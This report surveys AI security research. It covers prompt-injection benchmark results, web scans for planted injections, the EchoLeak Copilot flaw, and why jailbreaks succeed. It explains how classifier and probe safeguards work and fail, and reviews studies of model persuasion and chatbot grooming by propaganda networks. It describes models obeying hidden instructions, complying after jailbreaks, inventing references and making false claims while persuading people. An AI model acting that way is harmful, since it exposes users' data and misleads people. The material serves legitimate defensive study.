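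The gap between companies is large, but the comparison is not entirely even. Gray Swan tested Claude models without their special protections against injection, but tested rival models through their public services, which may include such protections. Anthropic, one of the companies being compared, also chose to publish the results. It tries to make the comparison fairer by leaving out models that took part in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models.

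In this test, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 38%. It was probably lower because nearly every attack fails in some scenarios.

Results vary far more between tests than between these models. The table gives the rates for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on. The browser results come from Anthropic's July card and the others from the September card. The "probes" are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

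| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attempts | What the attacks were adapted to | Success without probes | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | Nothing; a fixed set | 4.8% after 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | The scenarios, using earlier Claude models | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios | 0.39% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
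| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | The scenarios | 90.93% of attempts, all 40 scenarios | 18.21% of attempts, all 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | The scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.18% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browsing | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |

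The automated attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from failed attacks and improves them. For the earlier coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the 40 scenarios against older Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer models. Shade had therefore adapted to the tasks but not to the model it was attacking. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against that version, the probes stopped about four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 5, but at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded in every scenario.

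Anthropic regards this as a stress test and says real attackers would have a harder time, because they usually do not know the exact system they are attacking and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. Both points are reasonable, though the first is weaker for a popular product, which an attacker can buy and practise on.

Which setting looks most dangerous also depends on the attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported from the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 attempted attacks in one coding environment failed, while attacks on an agent operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%. By September, the order had reversed for Opus 5. The stronger coding attacker almost always succeeded, while attacks on the model operating a screen almost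 never did.

The browser result attracted the most attention. Opus 5 with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, let no attack through in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this as a big deal because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that injection may never be fully solved. The result is impressive, since attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios without these safeguards. But the testers reused attacks developed against Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how often attacks designed for Opus 5 in auto mode would succeed. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

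### When one safeguard weakens another

Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the earlier coding attacker. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic attributes nearly all of this to a different safeguard, a classifier that flags requests that could assist cyberattacks and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In this test, 95% of the requests that received a valid response went to the older model, including every request where the attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself and resisted the attack each time.

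The pattern was the same with the stronger attacker, whose success rate was 56.87%. All its successes were against the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. These results probably overstate Fable 5.1's resistance somewhat, because the classifier decided which requests it answered, and the attacks that looked least like cyberattacks may also have been the weakest. Still, the classifier, which was meant to guard against harmful users, sent the other requests to a model that outsiders could hijack more easily. Testing Fable 5.1 without its classifier would not have revealed this.

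Opus 5's rate in the earlier coding test rose from 0.56% in the July card to 2.68% in September, partly because Anthropic began counting such handovers. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled as having no extended reasoning had used it. A rate from a system card therefore needs to be reported with its date, configuration and number of attempts.

The models also keep changing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1.

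### What Google found on the web

To learn what attackers are doing outside laboratories, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google first looked for phrases typical of injections, then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged on the page. People then reviewed the results.

Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases. This further supports David C's warning about phrase filters. Besides missing reworded attacks, they would block a good deal of writing about security.

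Many of the real injections were not serious attacks. Some authors hid jokes telling an AI to change its tone. Others asked AI summarisers to add useful context for readers. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over their competitors, and some site owners tried to keep AI agents away. One owner tried to waste the agents' resources by sending them to a page that never finished loading.

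Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several pages with commands meant to delete the files on a user's machine. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. Most appeared to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and Google saw few signs of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. But detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

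Google published no counts with that 32% increase, so it could mean a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also covers only three months, which is too short to establish a steady rate of growth. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to automate their work.

Forcepoint, a security company, found more worrying examples in a separate search of public websites. Help Net Security reports that one page held complete instructions for an agent to make a PayPal payment, and another tried to steer agents towards a donation link. It says neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. These findings are compatible because people can share a crude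 tool without running a joint campaign.

The scan is only indirect evidence of N, the number of times agents read hostile text. Google counted pages, but a page does harm only if an agent visits it, and a single popular page could reach many agents. The archive also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including private email and shared office documents. An attacker who wants a particular company's data would probably use email or shared documents, where Google's method would not detect the attack.

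### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's email and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and the employee did not have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal material and send some of that material to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no customers who had been affected.

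EchoLeak proved that an attacker could steal data from a widely used office product by planting text, which neither a simulated bank account nor a scan of web pages can establish. It cannot be used to estimate how often such thefts happen. The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because an injected agent acts through its user's own account and the theft may look like ordinary work in the logs.

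## How do jailbreaks work, and how many do filters stop?

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak gets the model to answer anyway. Training has not prevented jailbreaks, so several companies also use classifiers to check requests and answers.

### Why trained refusals fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons jailbreaks work, one of which they call *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a user can word a request so that refusing would be an unlikely continuation of the text or a failure to follow instructions. The model's training to predict text or follow instructions then conflicts with its safety training, and sometimes outweighs it.

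The other cause is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns language from a much larger and more varied body of text than developers use for safety training. It can therefore understand kinds of input that its safety training did not cover, and may answer a harmful request written in one of those forms.

Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve either problem. The conflict between goals comes from what developers reward in training, whatever the model's size. A larger model may also be able to process more kinds of input that its safety training does not cover. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise, an attacker can write requests in a form that the model can interpret but a simpler filter cannot.

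Wei and colleagues tested their explanation by designing attacks around the two causes. The attacks succeeded on every request in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. This is good evidence that both weaknesses exist, but it doesn't rule out others. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two-cause explanation a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for some failures are still poorly understood.

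Later measurements support the doubts about size. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compares models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

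### When an answer is useful to an attacker

Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave an answer on the forbidden topic, whether or not the answer was accurate. That is reasonable for studying refusals, but an attacker needs answers that work, and jailbreaks can make a model less competent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions on a multiple-choice science test in their normal form, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and an attacker using the second jailbreak could put little trust in the answers.

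*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), focuses on universal jailbreaks, which it defines as ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject and obtain detailed and specific harmful information. The researchers have in mind a person without scientific training who wants to make a weapon, can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, needs help with many steps, and gains little from general knowledge.

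Suppose a task has ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, only as an illustration, and take the 60% from their most successful tester. Real attackers can retry a step or look up the answer elsewhere. A universal jailbreak removes most of the difficulty, because a method that works for one step will probably work for the next.

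Willison was disappointed that Anthropic asked its testers to find a single universal jailbreak that worked on every question, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of them would still reveal concerning gaps. His objection matters most for harms that can result from one good answer, such as a convincing phishing email.

To measure usefulness, Sharma and colleagues first put each question to an unguarded model (one without safety training) and listed the important information in its answers. A language model then scored each jailbroken answer against the list. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. However, some testers earned high scores with very long answers full of general technical material, which Sharma and colleagues considered much less helpful than the unguarded model's answers.

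### How the filters work

Anthropic's original system has two classifiers, which are themselves language models, and handles a request as follows:

1. The input classifier reads the request and estimates how likely it is to seek forbidden content. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the system refuses.
2. Otherwise, the main model begins to answer.
3. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful.
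4. If that probability passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. If it never does, the user receives the whole answer.

Users see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to judge it before it is finished. Each training answer has a single label, harmful or harmless, and the classifier learns to predict that label from every partial version of the answer. If pₜ is its estimate after t tokens of the probability that the full answer is harmful, and θ is the threshold, the software stops the answer at the first t for which pₜ > θ. Lowering θ stops more attacks, but also more harmless answers.

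The software around the classifier can fail too. In Anthropic's first test, the classifier correctly flagged the answers one tester received, but a programming error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the flag. As a result, the tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers from written rules, called a constitution, that list forbidden and permitted content. For example, the rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training used the rules to write many example requests and answers. Other software translated and reworded these examples and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers added harmless text so that the classifiers would learn what to allow. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and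 generate new examples.

### What Anthropic's first classifiers stopped

Anthropic first tested a prototype filter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, although nine showed it answering more than six. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it useless as a product.

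The next version covered chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and had a longer list of permitted content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude alone, and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues had discarded prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, so the 86% does not mean that most people who tried to jailbreak Claude would have succeeded. They also replayed a sample of the prompts that people had written while attacking the prototype. Claude alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of these, partly because the testers had often softened their questions to get past the classifiers. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and using both an input and an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. In both tests, the classifiers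 stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The improved version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, but extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it most affects people whose legitimate questions resemble forbidden ones, such as chemistry students.

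In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Participants had to obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 passed at least one question, and those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four participants passed all eight, but only in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

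Attackers had two advantages in the challenge that they would not have in reality. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a live product it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses. Even so, the result shows that the 4.4% figure, an average success rate for a fixed set of prompts, is a poor predictor of how long determined people will need to find one prompt that works almost every time.

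### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It therefore flags 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.9% of the requests it flags are malicious.

In general, if m is the malicious share of requests, r the share of attacks the classifier catches and f the share of innocent requests it flags, then

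share of flags that are right = rm / (rm + f(1 − m))

When as few as one in 10,000 messages is an attack, the share of flagged messages that are real attacks depends mostly on the false-flag rate. In a million messages, catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would raise that share only from about 1.9% to 2%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise it to about 16%.

The harm from false flags depends on what the company does with them. If the software only refuses the flagged requests, 5,000 people are briefly annoyed. If staff spend five minutes on each flag, they need about 425 hours to find 95 attacks. If the company closes every flagged account, it punishes about 53 innocent people for each attacker.

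A company can reduce false flags and computation by checking requests in stages. Suppose a first check that needs little computation flags 98 of the 100 attacks and 5% of the innocent requests. The system sends these roughly 50,000 requests to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. If that classifier flags 97% of the attacks it receives and 1% of the innocent requests, the system ends up flagging 95 attacks and about 500 innocent requests, so about 16% of the final flags are correct.

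If the second check uses 20 times as much compute as the first, running it on every request would take 20 million units. The staged system takes about two million, one million for each check. But the two attacks that the first check missed never reach the second classifier. The calculation also assumes that the second classifier can clear most of the innocent requests that the first flagged by mistake, which will not happen if both make the same mistakes.

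### Anthropic's staged version

The original classifiers could miss an answer that looks harmless on its own but is harmful when read with the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. This made jailbreaks harder to find but cost 50% more to run, so they then divided the work into stages.

In the final version, a *linear probe* makes the first check. The probe uses numbers that the main model has already computed while producing each token. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes only about 377,000 extra arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier.

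When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier and combines their scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Here z(probe) and z(classifier) are the scores before conversion into probabilities. Combining them helps because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their rankings of attempted jailbreaks agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers.

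Human testers attacked each version with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| Version | Computing cost, with the original at 100% | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
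| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clearly large, because on real traffic in December 2025 the probe sent only about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check. The improvement in security is less certain because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none even with no improvement. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between versions, which makes the comparison less reliable.

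Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours of testing. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but only with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### A comparison of 15 guardrails

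Anthropic developed and tested its own classifiers. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences from several companies and research groups. The researchers work at IBM, which makes one of those defences, Granite Guardian.

Zizzo and colleagues used two collections of prompts. The first had 9,543 harmless and 1,844 malicious prompts, from the same datasets they had used to train several simple classifiers of their own. The second had 10,327 harmless and 376 malicious prompts, from datasets that were not used to train those classifiers. In the table, "caught" is the share of malicious prompts that a defence flagged, and "flags right" is the share of its flags that were correct.

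| Defence | Caught, first collection | Caught, second collection | Flags right, first collection | Flags right, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, a simple classifier based on word counts | 61.8% | 39.6% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| BERT, a small language model | 91.7% | 74.7% | 97.0% | 47.1% |
| DeBERTa, a small language model | 96.3% | 91.0% | 97.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama Guard 2, from Meta | 73.3% | 49.7% | 94.6% | 45.3% |
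| Granite Guardian 3.0, from IBM | 91.6% | 94.4% | 90.5% | 39.8% |
| A language model acting as judge, based on Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails | 84.7% | 51.9% | 31.1% | 2.9% |

DeBERTa still caught most attacks in the second collection, but nearly half its flags were wrong. The share of correct flags fell partly because malicious prompts made up only 3.5% of the second collection, compared with 16% of the first. That difference alone would have lowered the share from 97.8% to about 89%. The rest of the fall came from false alarms, which rose from about 0.4% of harmless prompts to about 2.9%. In the example of one million requests, DeBERTa would flag 91 attacks and about 29,000 harmless requests at its rates on the second collection.

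The small classifiers did as well as or better than several defences that needed far more computing power. Zizzo and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The public collections may represent real jailbreaks well, in which case small classifiers give good protection for the computing power they use. Or the collections may be too narrow to reveal the advantages of larger models. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because its prompts were fixed and nobody adapted them to a particular defence.

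### How long does an expert need?

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. As of its *Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, it had found one for every system it tested. Finding a jailbreak for questions about biological misuse took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

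Good protection in one subject does not imply good protection in others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the institute's figures as about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute explains that companies may build a filter for only one subject, and that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to filter.

In 2026, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

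Even seven hours is little time for a determined group, though the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The measurement covers only the search for a jailbreak. Once someone publishes one that works, others can copy it in minutes until the company blocks it, so it also matters how quickly the company finds and fixes jailbreaks.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures the difficulty of jailbreaking a model in money. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four models against 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject.

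| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the test, warns that the lack of a universal jailbreak in the table does not certify a model as secure. The attacks were fixed in advance and did not change in response to the model. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the government institute's experts had found one. OpenAI's update may explain part of the difference, but experts who adapt their attack to one model can also find weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses.

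The large gap between companies also limits how much misuse any one of them can prevent, because an attacker refused by Claude can try Grok. Timm and colleagues say developers could close the gap with publicly described defences that their competitors already use, including separate checks on requests, answers and the model's reasoning.

### Where filters do not reach

A company can enforce a filter only while the model runs on computers the company controls. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run a copy. Those users can leave out the classifiers and cheaply remove the trained refusals. The developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded.

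The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that developers can leave some harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. It is still unclear how precise or effective this can be. The institute cites outside estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Filters on closed models may therefore only delay access to a dangerous ability by months. The institute sees value in the delay, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare.

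Filters also depend on recognising forbidden content from the text. A weapons filter can do this reasonably well because detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. Political falsehoods are harder to recognise because the same sentence, such as "The polling station on Mill Road closes at six", may be true in one town and false in another. A weapons filter would let the sentence through in either case, and a classifier would need reliable, current information about each election to tell whether it was true.

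## How do misinformation campaigns use and mislead language models?

Misinformation campaigners may use a language model to write false material or argue with people online. They may also publish false material where other people's models will find it and repeat it. A model can refuse a request that comes from a campaigner, but in the second case the request comes from someone with an honest question.

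### Asking a model for medical falsehoods

In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write realistic statements supporting 14 misleading medical claims. Each statement had to cite two papers from reputable journals. Every model received 50 requests. When a model refused, the researchers tried up to three more times with common kinds of jailbreak.

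The models complied with 126 of the 350 requests when asked directly and with another 174 after a jailbreak. The most resistant model, a reasoning version of GPT-4o that the researchers used through Microsoft's Copilot, still wrote the statement in 35 of 50 cases, 19 of them when asked directly. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek together wrote it in 99 of 100 cases.

Yang and colleagues also looked up 600 references that the models supplied. Of these, 336 did not exist, and another 51 were real papers that the models misrepresented. An editor could therefore catch many of the statements by ordinary fact-checking, although a careful campaigner could replace the bad references before publishing.

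These rates describe models from early 2025, and they probably overstate the problem even for those. Some of the claims were plainly false, such as that smoking is good for health. Others concerned open questions, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, and arguing one side of these is not necessarily disinformation.

A refusal by one model also doesn't stop operators from using another. In February 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published the same week, warns that operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work.

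### How far a conversation moves people

False material helps a campaign only if it changes what people think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move them towards a position the researchers had set. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

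Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average conversation moved people 9.4 points further than the control group. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect. They also measured what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message by it | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
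| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The small gain from personal information is surprising, because much of the worry about AI propaganda concerns messages tailored to each reader. The gain from choosing among drafts matters more for security. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which draft would change a participant's mind most, and used it to pick each reply. This increased a small open model's effect on people's views from 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaigner can run a model of that size on their own equipment, where no developer's filter applies.

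Hackenburg and colleagues used language models, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. They rated 81% as accurate, but the more persuasive setups tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the model made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

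The falsehoods do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion, and the errors were probably a by-product of making so many. A campaign that only asks a model to be convincing can therefore spread falsehoods that nobody in it wrote or ordered.

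### Models against expert persuaders

Unlike the 2025 experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

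| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

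In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and talking with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned something. This is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on readers noticing that something is wrong.

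But most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The participants were also paid, whereas a campaign has to find people willing to talk politics with a stranger for the 14 minutes that a typical policy conversation took. Its effect on average opinion is roughly the share of the public it reaches multiplied by the effect on each person. If it reached 2% of voters and moved them by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about a quarter of a point at first, and by about 0.04 points once the effect on each person had faded to 1.9 points. Repeated conversations might do more,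 but nobody has measured that over months.

Both sets of experiments concerned opinions on policy, and a person can change an opinion without coming to believe anything false. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and some in which models persuaded people to drop them.

### What real operations have achieved

OpenAI began reporting on influence operations among its users in May 2024. Michigan Public (2024) described how operators had used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, make images and fix code. The material had fewer language errors than before, but the operations did not reach large audiences. Some of the few real people who engaged with the posts did so to call them fake.

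OpenAI's later reports describe similar work on more subjects. According to the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one group of accounts invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The same operators used ChatGPT for clerical tasks, such as writing code to log in to many social media accounts, listing usernames and drafting reports to their superiors. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts that probably came from China. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a ban on Russian accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel.

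When such posts did attract attention, the writing was rarely the reason. OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that the popularity of the accounts posting them mattered more than the use of AI to write them. This is consistent with the persuasion experiments, in which the researchers supplied the audience. Models have made propaganda easier to write, but distributing it was already harder than writing it.

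OpenAI's reports cover only the operations it detected, and clumsy ones may be easier to detect. OpenAI also can't see what people do with open models on their own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues, citing press coverage and a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026, write that political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with members of the public. The low engagement with posts in 2024 is weak evidence about how well such conversations will work.

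### Reaching a model through web search

A misinformation campaign that struggles to find readers might instead target the chatbots people use. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people seem to read them. One of the sites, whose homepage The Decoder shows, had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

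The network published so many articles for so few readers that researchers suspected it had another purpose. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in early 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. The group called this tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its members wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

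Such an article can reach a chatbot most quickly through retrieval. Suppose the software fetches the five pages that best match a question. If someone asks whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, thousands of news reports match, and a Pravda page is unlikely to be among the top five. But if someone asks whether a Russian missile killed NATO generals in the city of Sumy, Pravda pages may be the only close match, because journalists rarely report that something did not happen. Researchers call this gap in reliable coverage a data void.

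### Two audits of the same network

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, put the figure at 5%. Much of the difference comes from how each team chose and worded its questions.

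| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false stories, all spread by the network | 13 questions: five based on NewsGuard's, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure details from Pravda stories |
| Wording | Neutral questions, leading questions, and requests from someone who wants to spread the story | Neutral yes-or-no questions that also ask for sources |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
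| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, in some cases even with a warning, according to Alyukov and colleagues | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33% of answers | 5% of answers (21 of 416) |

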